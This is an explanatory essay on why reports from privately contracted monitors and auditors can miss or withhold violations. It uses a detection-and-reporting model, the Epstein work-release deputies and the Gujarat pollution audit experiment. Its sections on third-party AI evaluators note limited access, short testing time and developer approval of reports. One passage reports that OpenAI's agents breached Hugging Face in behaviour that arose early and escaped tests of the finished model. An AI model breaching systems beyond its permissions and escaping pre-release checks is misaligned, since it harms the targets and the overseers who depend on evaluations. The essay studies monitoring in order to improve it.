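# The reliability of privately contracted monitors and third-party auditors

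## What privately contracted monitors do and how they fail

A privately contracted monitor watches the conduct of a person, company or machine and reports on it to others. The watched party chooses the monitor, pays it or decides whether to give it access. Examples include accountants who audit a company's books, laboratories that test AI models before release, and inspectors who certify factories. Courts, regulators, investors and customers act on the reports but can seldom repeat the work themselves.

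Every private monitoring arrangement has three roles. The *supervised party* is the person, company or AI system being watched. The *monitor* is an outsider whose job is to observe the supervised party and report on it; auditors and evaluators are monitors. The *relying party* acts on the report without being able to check it, such as a judge deciding whether an offender has kept to the terms of a sentence, or a bank lending against audited accounts. The supervised party often pays the monitor, although the work is for the relying party's benefit. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012), a study of how government agencies use private inspectors, defines a third party as an outside auditor or consultant paid by the regulated business. When the supervised party is an AI system, the monitor's contract is with the system's developer, whose own safety practices may also be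 under review.

Much of what the monitor sees is confidential, which is one reason the relying party cannot check the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, accepts that many details relevant to safety should stay secret and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. Anthropic, one of the developers, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In other fields the obstacle is cost, since an investor who wanted to verify an audit would have to repeat it without the auditor's right of entry. Some conduct, such as an afternoon of supervision, also leaves little to re-examine afterwards.

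The quality of the monitor's work is just as hard to see. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) treats audit quality as unobservable and tests how well various proxies predict alleged failings. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) argues that the audit firm's brand name conveys an audit's credibility to outsiders. For AI companies, even the terms of engagement are obscure, because developers usually grant access through individual contracts, which Brundage and colleagues note the public rarely sees.

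### The main kinds of monitor

Some courts and sheriffs let offenders serve part of a sentence outside jail if they pay for their own supervision. The monitor may be a private probation company, a firm that runs electronic tags, or officers whose hours the offender pays for. The court relies on the monitor to report whether offenders were where they were supposed to be.

A company that settles a case with prosecutors or a regulator may have to accept and pay for a compliance monitor, typically a lawyer or consultant who checks over months or years whether the company has fixed its practices. *Third Party and Appointed Monitorships* (2021), a handbook chapter on the history of the role, describes these monitors as lightly regulated and suggests that concern for their reputation may currently be the most effective limit on them. It also calls for empirical study of whether monitorships work.

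Financial auditors examine a company's accounts and issue an opinion that investors and lenders use. The US Supreme Court has said that auditors have a "public watchdog" function, which demands total independence from the client. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US campaign group, quotes that language and objects that the corporations are still the auditors' clients, and that auditors have every reason to keep them happy.

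Environmental certifiers check claims about pollution, forests or fisheries. Under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which covered more than 11,000 industrial sites when McAllister wrote, each operator submits its annual emissions figures with an opinion from a verifier it has hired. The verifier looks for "material" errors, with a threshold of two or five per cent depending on the type of site, so an operator can receive a clean report (one that records no violation) even if its figures are slightly wrong. Factory auditors do similar work on labour conditions. Clothing and sportswear brands require their suppliers to undergo these audits, and by the mid-2000s hundreds of brands and retailers were commissioning tens of thousands of them a year.

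Third-party evaluators of AI test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Others, such as the consulting firm Accenture, do the work commercially. Governments also run testing institutes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes among its outside testers, along with METR and two other private laboratories. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations as embedded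 evaluators, whose staff are meant to work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the team members and choose which OpenAI staff they spoke to.

### Detection and reporting

The accounting literature has a compact way to describe how good a monitor is. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The definition carries over to any monitor and any violation. Let *d*, the detection probability, be the chance that the monitor notices a violation that has occurred, and let *r*, the reporting probability, be the chance that the monitor reports a violation it has noticed. Then the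 chance *q* that a violation reaches the relying party is

*q* = *d* × *r*

Suppose *d* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5. Then *q* is 0.3. Out of 100 violations the monitor notices 60 and reports 30. It knows of 30 more and keeps them to itself, and it never sees the remaining 40. The relying party hears of 30 and has no means of telling how the other 70 went missing. (The multiplication does not require that noticing and reporting be independent of each other, because *r* counts only the violations that the monitor has already noticed.)

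A scrupulous monitor that detects little, with *d* at 0.3 and *r* at 1, produces the same *q* of 0.3 but needs a different remedy. Better access, more time or more skill could double its result. For the monitor that withholds half of what it finds, perfect detection would raise *q* only to 0.5, while perfect reporting would raise it to 0.6. If *r* is zero, better access doesn't help the relying party at all.

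The words "market assessed" also make quality a matter of what outsiders believe about the auditor, and an auditor can keep a good reputation after its work has declined. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms deserve more trust because they have more clients to lose if a cover-up comes to light. Simunic and Stein found parts of this theory vague, especially the link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach. Their criticism has merit, because the fear of losing other clients gives a firm a reason to report what it has found, and may make it look harder, but does not give it skill or access.

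Rajgopal and colleagues cite DeAngelo's definition alongside a broader one from Mark DeFond and Jieying Zhang, who in 2014 described higher audit quality as greater assurance that the financial reporting itself is of high quality. Their definition covers more than catching breaches, but it does not divide into two parts that can be examined separately. The product *d* × *r* also has gaps. It treats reporting as a yes or a no, but a monitor can report a violation in words that hide how serious it is. It stops at the moment of the report, although courts and inquiries often question monitors years later. It also leaves out false alarms, which are reports of violations that never took place.

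### How monitoring fails

A monitor may fail to see the violation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an AI company. Until recently, evaluators had tended to receive only the finished model, shortly before its release. The behaviour behind the breach arose much earlier in development, so Apollo, itself an evaluator, concludes that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo is a candidate for the deeper access it recommends, but its argument about timing holds regardless. A monitor may also miss a violation because it has too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and received four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least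 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, but its *d* was still lower than it might have been.

A monitor may also see the violation and not report it. The usual explanation is fee dependence, the monitor's reliance on present or future income from the party it reports on. Toffel (2017), in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, observes that for-profit monitors, whom the monitored firms typically select and pay, have incentives to play down problems to keep the client or sell it other services. These incentives are a reason to suspect that monitors leave violations unreported, but showing that they do requires comparing their reports with an independent measurement of the same conduct.

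A report can include a finding but soften it, through wording, prominence or context that makes it look smaller than it was. The pressure to soften can come from outside the monitor. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. OpenAI had given METR considerable access, including to the raw reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. This access helped detection, but the approval requirement gave OpenAI some control over the reporting. The note is not evidence that OpenAI changed the text, but readers cannot find out whether it did. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about public information on AI evaluations in general, which rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

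The last failure comes after the supervision has ended, in a *later account*, which is a statement about that supervision based on memory, surviving records or both. A monitor who kept no log may have to reconstruct a day that seemed ordinary at the time, and may by then have a career to protect or a lawsuit to fight. The account can be false because the witness lies or mistakes a memory of the usual routine for a memory of that day.

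Only some of these failures involve dishonesty, and the record of bad audits supports this. Rajgopal and colleagues read the allegations against auditors in 141 enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and 153 investor lawsuits. The most common charge, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had gathered too little sound evidence. Failure to exercise due professional care came next with 177 cases, followed by inadequate planning and supervision with 126 and lack of independence from the client with 122. The categories overlap because one case usually contains several charges. Nearly all the lawsuits and most of the SEC matters were settled, so the counts measure allegations rather than court findings. They also come only from audits bad enough to attract a case. One would most expect to find corrupted auditors in that group, yet insufficient evidence was alleged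 more often than lack of independence.

Enforcement figures cannot show how often auditors are complicit. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 (17 per cent) of 533 cases in which a company had misrepresented its accounts. They decline to call that rate too low, because an auditor is unlikely to have been complicit in every case; some clients deceive their auditors too.

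### The case for private monitors

McAllister argues that governments do not send their own inspectors, despite these failures, because they have too few. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected 115,000, or just over one per cent, of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006. Each year it inspected an average of 24 per cent of the facilities it regulates. The number of sites subject to the Clean Water Act doubled in a decade, while the states' enforcement budgets barely changed. Government inspectors may also lack the authority to examine how imported goods were made.

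Private monitors can supply staff and expertise. The inspection industry began in the 1800s, when marine insurers hired people to check that ships were seaworthy, and it now employs specialists whom an agency would otherwise have to recruit and train. The supervised party pays the direct cost. Massachusetts has private professionals oversee the clean-up of hazardous waste sites. It had estimated that it would need 519 staff to run the programme alone and 324 with private help, but by 2005 it was managing with 165. McAllister adds that a business may speak more openly to a monitor who has no power to punish it. Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors for AI, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed.

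In many fields, the realistic alternative to a private monitor is unverified self-reporting. Large US polluters, for example, estimate their own toxic releases for a public register, and generally nobody verifies the figures. McAllister cites a 2004 study by the Environmental Integrity Project and the Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention, which suggested that the register understated releases by about 15 per cent overall and that actual releases of some toxins might be five times the reported figure.

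Under the formula, a mediocre monitor that visits every site can bring more violations to light than an excellent one that visits few. A government inspector might notice 90 per cent of violations and report every one, but reach only 24 per cent of sites in a year, the FDA's average. If violations are spread evenly across sites, about 22 in 100 would come to light. The private monitor in the earlier example, with *d* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, would bring 30 in 100 to light if it visited every site.

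McAllister supports private monitors only if the rules are strong and agencies audit the auditors. She cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning of what happens when auditors lack independence. She also concedes that many legal standards take judgement to apply, which is an argument for keeping the decision with public officials. Independence is a weakness of the Massachusetts programme, because the professionals who certify a clean-up also do much of the work. The programme's low staff numbers do not show that the sites are clean.

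A count of discovered violations also leaves out the false assurance that clean reports can give. The private monitor has been to every site, and the 70 violations it missed or withheld are at sites with clean reports. Most of the violations the government inspector misses are at sites nobody visited, and a careful relying party knows it has no information about those sites.

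## Reading a report of no violations: the deputies Jeffrey Epstein paid for

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty to sex offences in Florida in 2008, spent much of his jail sentence at a private office, where he paid for sheriff's deputies to be on duty. The deputies filed 494 reports and recorded no violations in them. Two women later alleged that they were sex trafficked at the office during those months. The reports are weak evidence against that allegation even if every deputy was honest.

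### How the supervision worked

The fullest account is the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Investigative Summary* (2021). The department (FDLE), a state police agency, examined the conduct of the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office on the governor's orders. Epstein had pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. The court sentenced him to 18 months in the county jail, of which he served about 13, followed by a year of house arrest. From 10 October 2008 the sheriff's office let him out to work as president of the Florida Science Foundation, a name registered with the state ten days after his sentencing. At first he could be at the foundation's office from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., six days a week. By the middle of June 2009 his hours there were 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, and from 4 July he could also spend two hours a day at his house.

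The terms allowed him to meet only business associates, not family, friends, girlfriends or minors. He wore a GPS ankle monitor, and the unit that ran the work-release programme made 32 unannounced checks at the office, all without incident.

The paid deputies were in addition to this. Florida law lets a sheriff hire out off-duty deputies for private security, and Epstein applied for them on the day he applied for work release. His attorney paid the sheriff's office $128,136 in 11 cheques on the foundation's behalf, and the office passed the deputies' wages on to them. The 91 deputies who worked the detail averaged five or six reports each and, if all the money reached them, about $1,400 each, so few can have depended on Epstein for much of their income.

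Each deputy had to stay in the lobby of the office suite for the whole shift, while Epstein worked and held his meetings in a private office at the back. According to FDLE, the deputies did not have to search that office before he arrived, monitor his meetings or look at his computer. They had to check each visitor's identification and write the name, date and time in a log. The log was the best record of whom Epstein met, and the sheriff's office later destroyed it. Its staff told FDLE that they had followed the normal schedules for disposing of old records.

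Even a surviving log might have had gaps. *It's not supposed to be a vacation*, a report by the local television station WPTV, which obtained about 500 pages of the deputies' notes, quotes a November 2008 entry in which a deputy wrote that Epstein often used a back entrance. The quoted entry doesn't show where that entrance led. Visitors could have come and gone without passing the deputy if it led into the suite, but they would still have had to cross the lobby if it led only into the building.

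### Guards or supervisors

Epstein's attorney and the sheriff's commanders gave different reasons for hiring the deputies. In a letter to the sheriff's office, the attorney asked to hire them "out of an abundance of caution", to keep Epstein safe and unauthorised people out, and said this was "not a requirement of the program". The commanders told FDLE under oath that it was a requirement. They said that the nature of Epstein's offences had worried them and that the deputies provided extra monitoring to protect the public. FDLE reported both versions and described the deputies' primary function as both providing Epstein with personal security and making sure that he kept to the contract.

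Guarding a client and supervising an offender require attention to different people. A bodyguard watches for strangers who might harm the client, and does the job well by letting expected guests straight in. Someone supervising an offender has to ask who those guests are and what happens once they are inside.

Many of the deputies' notes read like a bodyguard's. One deputy wrote that Epstein was "very happy with the service we're providing him", and WPTV counted at least 12 entries in which deputies said they had stayed at the front desk and kept out unwanted guests or trespassers. The office's records also contained instructions for deputies to refer to Epstein as their "client", according to the Miami Herald's *Epstein paid Palm Beach deputy to get special treatment in jail, ex-aide says* (2026). In July 2009, a deputy who was unsure of his duties at Epstein's house asked his sergeant,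 who said the function was "to provide security", according to The Daily Beast's *We Found Red Flags All Over Jeffrey Epstein's Jail Records*, an analysis by a researcher who had requested the files.

The commanders may still have been telling the truth, since they could have insisted on the deputies in conversation and left the attorney to present the idea as his client's own. Their version also fits the contract's supervisory terms, including the ban on seeing friends and minors. But the commanders gave that version about a decade later, to investigators who were examining their decisions, while the letter dates from the time of the request. The lobby post also fits the attorney's version better, since a deputy stationed there could work as a guard but couldn't fully supervise Epstein.

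The confusion of roles also affected what counted as a violation. Epstein had permission to be at his house from 12.30 to 2.30 p.m. WPTV found a note recording a stay of two and a half hours on 10 July 2009, and The Daily Beast found one recording a stay of the same length on 11 July. Travel may explain the extra half-hour, or a commander may have approved it. The deputies recorded the times and reported no violation. A reader who sees only the total of zero violations would not know about these entries.

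### What people said afterwards

Much of the later testimony dates from 2019, when the case became national news again. One of the paid deputies spoke anonymously for WPTV's *PBSO deputy who guarded Jeffrey Epstein on work release witnessed unusual treatment*, which appeared after the two women filed their lawsuits on 20 August 2019. (PBSO is the sheriff's office.) The deputy said his orders were to sit at the front and log anyone who came in, and that at Epstein's house he had to stay in the driveway. He could not rule out that abuse had happened during his shifts.

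He had reasons to shade his account, since he can be blamed for less if he was allowed to see less. He also said that he feared retaliation from the sheriff's office, which he called vindictive, and his anonymity makes his account harder to check. But FDLE later confirmed the lobby post and that deputies had no duty to search the house, so the core of his account does not rest on his word alone. He was only guessing when he suggested that the office got rid of the log to protect itself. The sheriff's office told WPTV that his allegations were "factually untrue and/or inaccurate" and, citing FDLE's investigation, declined to say more.

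Michael Gauger, the chief deputy and second in command, described much stricter supervision. The Daily Beast quotes him as saying in 2019 that Epstein "was not allowed to go out for lunch" and "had to stay in that office the entire time". This was wrong for the last two and a half weeks, because commanders had approved the daily home visits on 30 June 2009. FDLE identified Gauger as the highest-ranking officer involved in approving the work-release arrangements. In an undated video, he also said that his team had monitored the visitors' sign-in sheet "very closely". WPTV contrasted this with a deputy's note that Epstein's secretary had secured the sheet in a safe. FDLE says that securing it was the deputy's job.

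Gauger was defending decisions he had taken part in. He had also had private contact with Epstein, according to emails released by the US Justice Department. The Miami Herald's *How Jeffrey Epstein sought to infiltrate the justice system* used those emails to report that Epstein, while still in custody, passed messages to Gauger through his therapist. After Epstein's release, Gauger met him for lunch and, in September 2009, went to dinner at the mansion where Epstein was under house arrest. Gauger told the paper that Epstein had claimed to know of improprieties by jail guards, and that nothing came of the tip. These are good reasons to trust the forms over Gauger's recollection wherever the two conflict, though they don't prove that he meant to mislead anyone in 2019. He could have forgotten two weeks of home visits after ten years.

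The most serious allegation has been tested the least. Epstein's former assistant Sarah Kellen told the US House Oversight Committee on 21 May 2026 that Epstein had arranged for an officer at the jail to receive cash and Disneyland tickets. The committee published the interview transcript alongside *Chairman Comer and Republican Lawmakers Seek DOJ Investigation into Sexual Assault Allegations* (2026). Her evidence is second-hand. According to the Miami Herald, she said she knew about the cash and tickets from a paralegal who had complained about the long drive to deliver them, and that she did not know what Epstein received in return. Nothing in the reported testimony connects the officer with the paid detail at the office.

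*Former Epstein assistant Sarah Kellen testified before the House committee* (Barajas, 2026) reports that Kellen says Epstein abused her while she managed the logistics of his relations with girls and young women, so she has an interest in how others judge her role. The Miami Herald could not reach the officer or the paralegal. A spokeswoman for the sheriff's office said that nobody had investigated the claim as part of the Epstein case and that there were no plans to do so. The claim may be true, but for now it is weak evidence either way.

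### The state's own clean report

FDLE found no evidence that any identified member of the sheriff's office had committed a crime, and no financial evidence that Epstein had improperly influenced any of them. A state attorney from another part of Florida reviewed the summary and agreed.

This too is a report of no violations, but FDLE was looking only for crimes. It accepted that Epstein had received "differential treatment" but did not pursue this because it was not criminal. It also found a rule that barred the sheriff's employees from business transactions with inmates, both in custody and for a year afterwards. The staff told FDLE that nobody had considered this rule before approving the paid deputies. FDLE did not decide whether anyone had broken it, because that would not have been a crime either. The sheriff's own internal inquiry had a wider scope when he announced it in 2019. According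 to Anderson's *Florida sheriff investigates Epstein's time spent outside of jail*, it was to cover whether the deputies had violated any rules or regulations.

FDLE also had little evidence about what happened in the back office. The log was gone and Epstein was dead. The two women, one of whom was 17 at the time of the alleged events, declined to be interviewed. The Washington Examiner's *Florida investigators clear Palm Beach officials of wrongdoing in Epstein case* adds that the women's attorney had texted an investigator that there was "no alleged wrongdoing by deputies". That message helps clear the deputies of complicity, but it isn't evidence that no abuse happened, because a deputy in the lobby might not have known about it. The Miami Herald's *Palm Beach County's handling of Jeffrey Epstein wasn't corrupt, Florida investigation finds* reports that FDLE found insufficient evidence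 of abuse during work release. The newspaper could not tell whether investigators had questioned the women who worked in Epstein's office.

By 2026, the sheriff's office was overstating the finding. Its spokeswoman told the Miami Herald that FDLE had determined there was "NO inappropriate or criminal activity" by anyone involved in the work release or the paid detail. FDLE had found only that there was no evidence of crime, and it had declined to answer the questions about inappropriate conduct.

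### What one clean report is worth

A clean report should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a violation took place. How far it should fall depends on *q*, the detection probability *d* multiplied by the reporting probability *r*. If *p* is the chance the reader gave to a violation before seeing the report, and the monitor never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains afterwards is

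*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the chance that a violation occurred and the monitor missed or withheld it, and the denominator is the chance of a clean report for any reason, including that no violation occurred.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* or *r* for Epstein's deputies. Imagine 1,000 offenders on work release, of whom 300 break their terms, so that *p* is 30 per cent. A weak monitor, with *q* at 0.1, reports 30 of the 300. The other 270 get clean reports, and so do the 700 who complied. Of the 970 clean reports, 270 are wrong, or about 28 per cent. A clean report therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that an offender broke the terms only from 30 per cent to 28.

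If the same offenders have a strong monitor, one that notices nine in ten violations and reports nine in ten of those it notices, then *q* is 0.81. The monitor reports 243 of the 300 violators and misses or withholds the other 57, so 57 of the 757 clean reports are wrong. A clean report therefore leaves about a 7.5 per cent chance of a violation.

The starting estimate also matters. If a reader first puts the chance of a violation at 60 per cent, perhaps because of the offender's record, a clean report from the strong monitor lowers it only to about 22 per cent.

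A deputy who reported everything he noticed, but could notice only one violation in ten from his chair, would be no better than the weak monitor. This limits how much FDLE's finding can support the reliability of the forms. Evidence that the deputies took no bribes is a reason to raise one's estimate of *r*, but it doesn't show how much they could see.

*q* also differs from one violation to another, even for the same deputy on the same shift. If Epstein had walked out through the lobby at noon, the deputy would probably have noticed and the ankle monitor should have raised an alert, so the forms are fair evidence that he was at the office when he was supposed to be. *q* was far lower for a forbidden meeting in the back room, because a visitor who gave a false reason for coming would have looked like any other business associate. The anonymous deputy recalled that the people working in the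 suite appeared to be well-dressed women of about 20.

### Why 494 forms add so little

A defender of the arrangement could argue that even weak evidence adds up over many forms, which would be true if each form were an independent test. Suppose that a violation, if there was one, went on during every shift, and that each deputy had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing and reporting it. If the chance of a violation again starts at 30 per cent, 20 clean forms would lower it to about 5 per cent, 36 would lower it to below 1 per cent, and 494 would make it negligible.

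The forms were not independent tests, because every deputy sat in the same place under the same instructions. If the first deputy could not see into the back office, neither could the other 90. The table, again using illustrative figures, shows what happens when there is some chance that the violation is completely out of the deputies' sight. In every row, a single form has the same one-in-ten chance of revealing a violation.

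| If there is a violation, the chance that it is out of every deputy's sight | Chance of a violation after 1 clean form | After 20 clean forms | After 494 clean forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 28% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

In the middle row, the first 20 forms make it unlikely that anything is going on in view of the lobby, which leaves nothing for further forms to rule out. In the bottom row, the first deputy would have been certain to notice and report anything in view, so the other 493 forms could add nothing to his.

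Monitors may report no violations because they are reluctant to report them, just as they may because they cannot see them. The 91 deputies all worked for one office, whose commanders had approved the arrangement. If the anonymous deputy was right about how the office treated people who raised concerns, his colleagues had the same reason to keep quiet. He also said he gave up the shifts partly because he could not see what happened inside the house. The work was voluntary, so deputies who disliked the arrangement could leave the shifts to those who didn't mind.

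Gauger told the Miami Herald in 2026 that he had rotated the jail deputies frequently so that Epstein could not win any of them over. Spreading the office shifts across 91 deputies may have given some of the same protection, and so raised *r*. But each new deputy sat in the same lobby chair, so the turnover could not raise *d*. One deputy ordered to check the back office at irregular times would have improved the monitoring more than another 90 deputies in the lobby.

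The 32 unannounced checks came closer to this because they did not depend on the paid deputies, but they averaged only about one every nine days over the 285 days of work release. If they fell at random during a 12-hour working day, an hour-long forbidden meeting had roughly a one in a hundred chance of coinciding with a check. Even then, the officer would have had to go into the back room and recognise the visitor as someone Epstein was not allowed to see.

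Comparing records made by different people at different places could have revealed more. On 6 July 2009 a deputy noted that Epstein left the office at ten in the evening. The jail's sheet shows that he signed back in at eleven, after a journey of about four miles. The Daily Beast noticed the gap by comparing the two documents. A stop on the way or a careless entry could explain it, but neither document alone would have shown it. The jail's sheets were poorly suited to this kind of comparison because no officer had signed them on 30 of the 77 days that the researcher could examine.

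Federal prosecutors had no one in the lobby, but they found problems within two months of the start of Epstein's work release. In November 2008 they told his lawyers that it was a "material breach" of his agreement with the government, according to the Miami Herald's *As Epstein's cushy jail sentence raised concerns*. In December they wrote to the sheriff's office. Their letter, *Work Release Application of Jeffrey Epstein* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, 2008), explains that a prosecutor had obtained his file through a public records request, searched the internet and made a few telephone calls. The file described his conviction for procuring a minor only as "prostitution". An apparent second version of the letter, on the website Epstein Exposed, adds that the foundation's tax returns listed him as working one hour a week without pay. Either Epstein or his lawyer,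 Darren Indyke, had signed those returns, and the file named Indyke as Epstein's "supervisor" at work.

These objections concerned Epstein's fitness for the programme, not his conduct at the office. The sheriff's office kept him on it, and FDLE later accepted that he had qualified under the rules, noting that the federal officials had themselves said the decision was the sheriff's. But the prosecutor had checked the file against tax records and telephone calls, which did not depend on information gathered in Epstein's lobby.

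## Choosing and paying the monitor

Probably few of the deputies in Epstein's lobby depended on him for much of their income, but most private monitors earn their living from the parties they report on. Researchers have studied this dependence on fees most closely among financial auditors, but the best evidence on how to reduce it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### How payment changes a report

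A company that dislikes an audit report can hire a different auditor the following year. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that companies are more likely to switch after a critical report. Auditors decide what to write knowing that criticism makes them more likely to lose the client.

An auditor often expects to earn more from a client than the current fee. Some auditors offer new clients a discount, a practice known as low-balling, and hope to recover it later by raising the fee or selling other services. By 1999 those other services brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70 per cent of their profits. Moore and colleagues list studies on both sides of the dispute over whether large consulting fees have biased audits.

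A simple comparison shows how these pressures combine. Let *F* be the future profit that a monitor expects from a client, and *k* the amount by which a critical report raises the chance of losing that client. Let *c* be the chance that a concealed violation later comes to light, and *L* what the monitor would lose if it did. A monitor that cared only about money would conceal the violation when

*k* × *F* > *c* × *L*

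Suppose a monitor expects $100,000 in future profit from a client, and a critical report would make the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting a violation would cost the monitor $30,000 on average. If a concealed violation has a 1 per cent chance of surfacing and would then cost the monitor $2 million, concealment costs only $20,000 on average. If the monitor also hopes to make $200,000 in profit by selling the client consulting, the average cost of reporting rises to $90,000. These figures are invented, but they show why even a ruinous penalty may not deter concealment if it is unlikely enough.

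Individual auditors can have more at stake than their firm does. A large firm can survive the loss of one client, but the career of the partner in charge may depend on keeping that client. Auditors also often take jobs with the companies they audit, so some are assessing a possible future employer.

Competition between monitors can make audits less reliable. It rewards quality in most markets, but a client that wants a clean report may prefer a bad audit to a good one. Monitors can then win business by being lenient, or by charging less and skipping some of the work.

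Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception and that biased monitors usually don't realize they are biased. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to examine contrary evidence more harshly, and studies have found that professional auditors do the same. An auditor's task also encourages bias, because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to accept or reject them. People are more willing to accept someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves.

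Small concessions to a client can grow into larger ones. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, came to approve Enron's accounts. In their account, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. The next year, the client breaks the rules slightly, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit, and by the fourth both are hiding what they did.

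Later experiments support the idea that the bias can be sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests they believed what they said.

If most monitors go wrong this way, heavier penalties will do less than the comparison above implies, because monitors who believe their own reports don't think they have anything to conceal. The bias affects detection as well as reporting, since an auditor who explains away a suspicious entry doesn't recognize the violation behind it.

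Sincere bias is hard to prove in any single case. When the SEC held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, the accounting industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that there will be no incriminating memo if nobody intended to deceive. This is a fair answer, but the absence of a memo can't support their theory either. They accept that there is only indirect evidence on whether the power to hire and fire auditors harms audits.

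Toffel and Jodi Short reviewed studies of financial auditors, auditors in government regulatory programmes and inspectors of working conditions in supply chains. They concluded that monitors are more lenient when they have a longstanding relationship with the firm they monitor, can sell it other services, are paid directly by it, face more competition or have less training. They recommend ending direct payment and the sale of other services, rotating monitors and setting training standards.

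When monitors are rotated, the new one has to learn how the client works and may miss problems that the old one would have caught. Rotation makes most sense where familiarity lowers the reporting probability *r* more than it raises the detection probability *d*.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the supervised party no longer chooses or pays its monitor. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

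The old system already had several of the safeguards that reformers recommend. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and it punished polluters when it had evidence against them. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

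Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants were paying, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

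The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system at random and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
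- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are independent second measurements of something a monitor has already reported. They covered a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, and the colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

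Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors were not expecting them. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks put only 19 per cent there. Honest measurement errors would not produce such a cluster, but an auditor inventing a number to pass without attracting attention might well choose one in that range.

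At plants under the old system, about 44 in every 100 back-check readings across all pollutants broke the limit, but auditors reported only about 16 in 100 as violations. Even if every violation they reported was real, *q*, the chance that a violation reached the regulator, was only about 0.35. At plants under the new system, about 39 in 100 readings broke the limit and auditors reported about 33. The same calculation gives a *q* of up to 0.86. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

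Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Comparing those firms' readings directly with back-checks gives weaker evidence, because the sample is smaller and the estimate, though in the same direction, could be due to chance.

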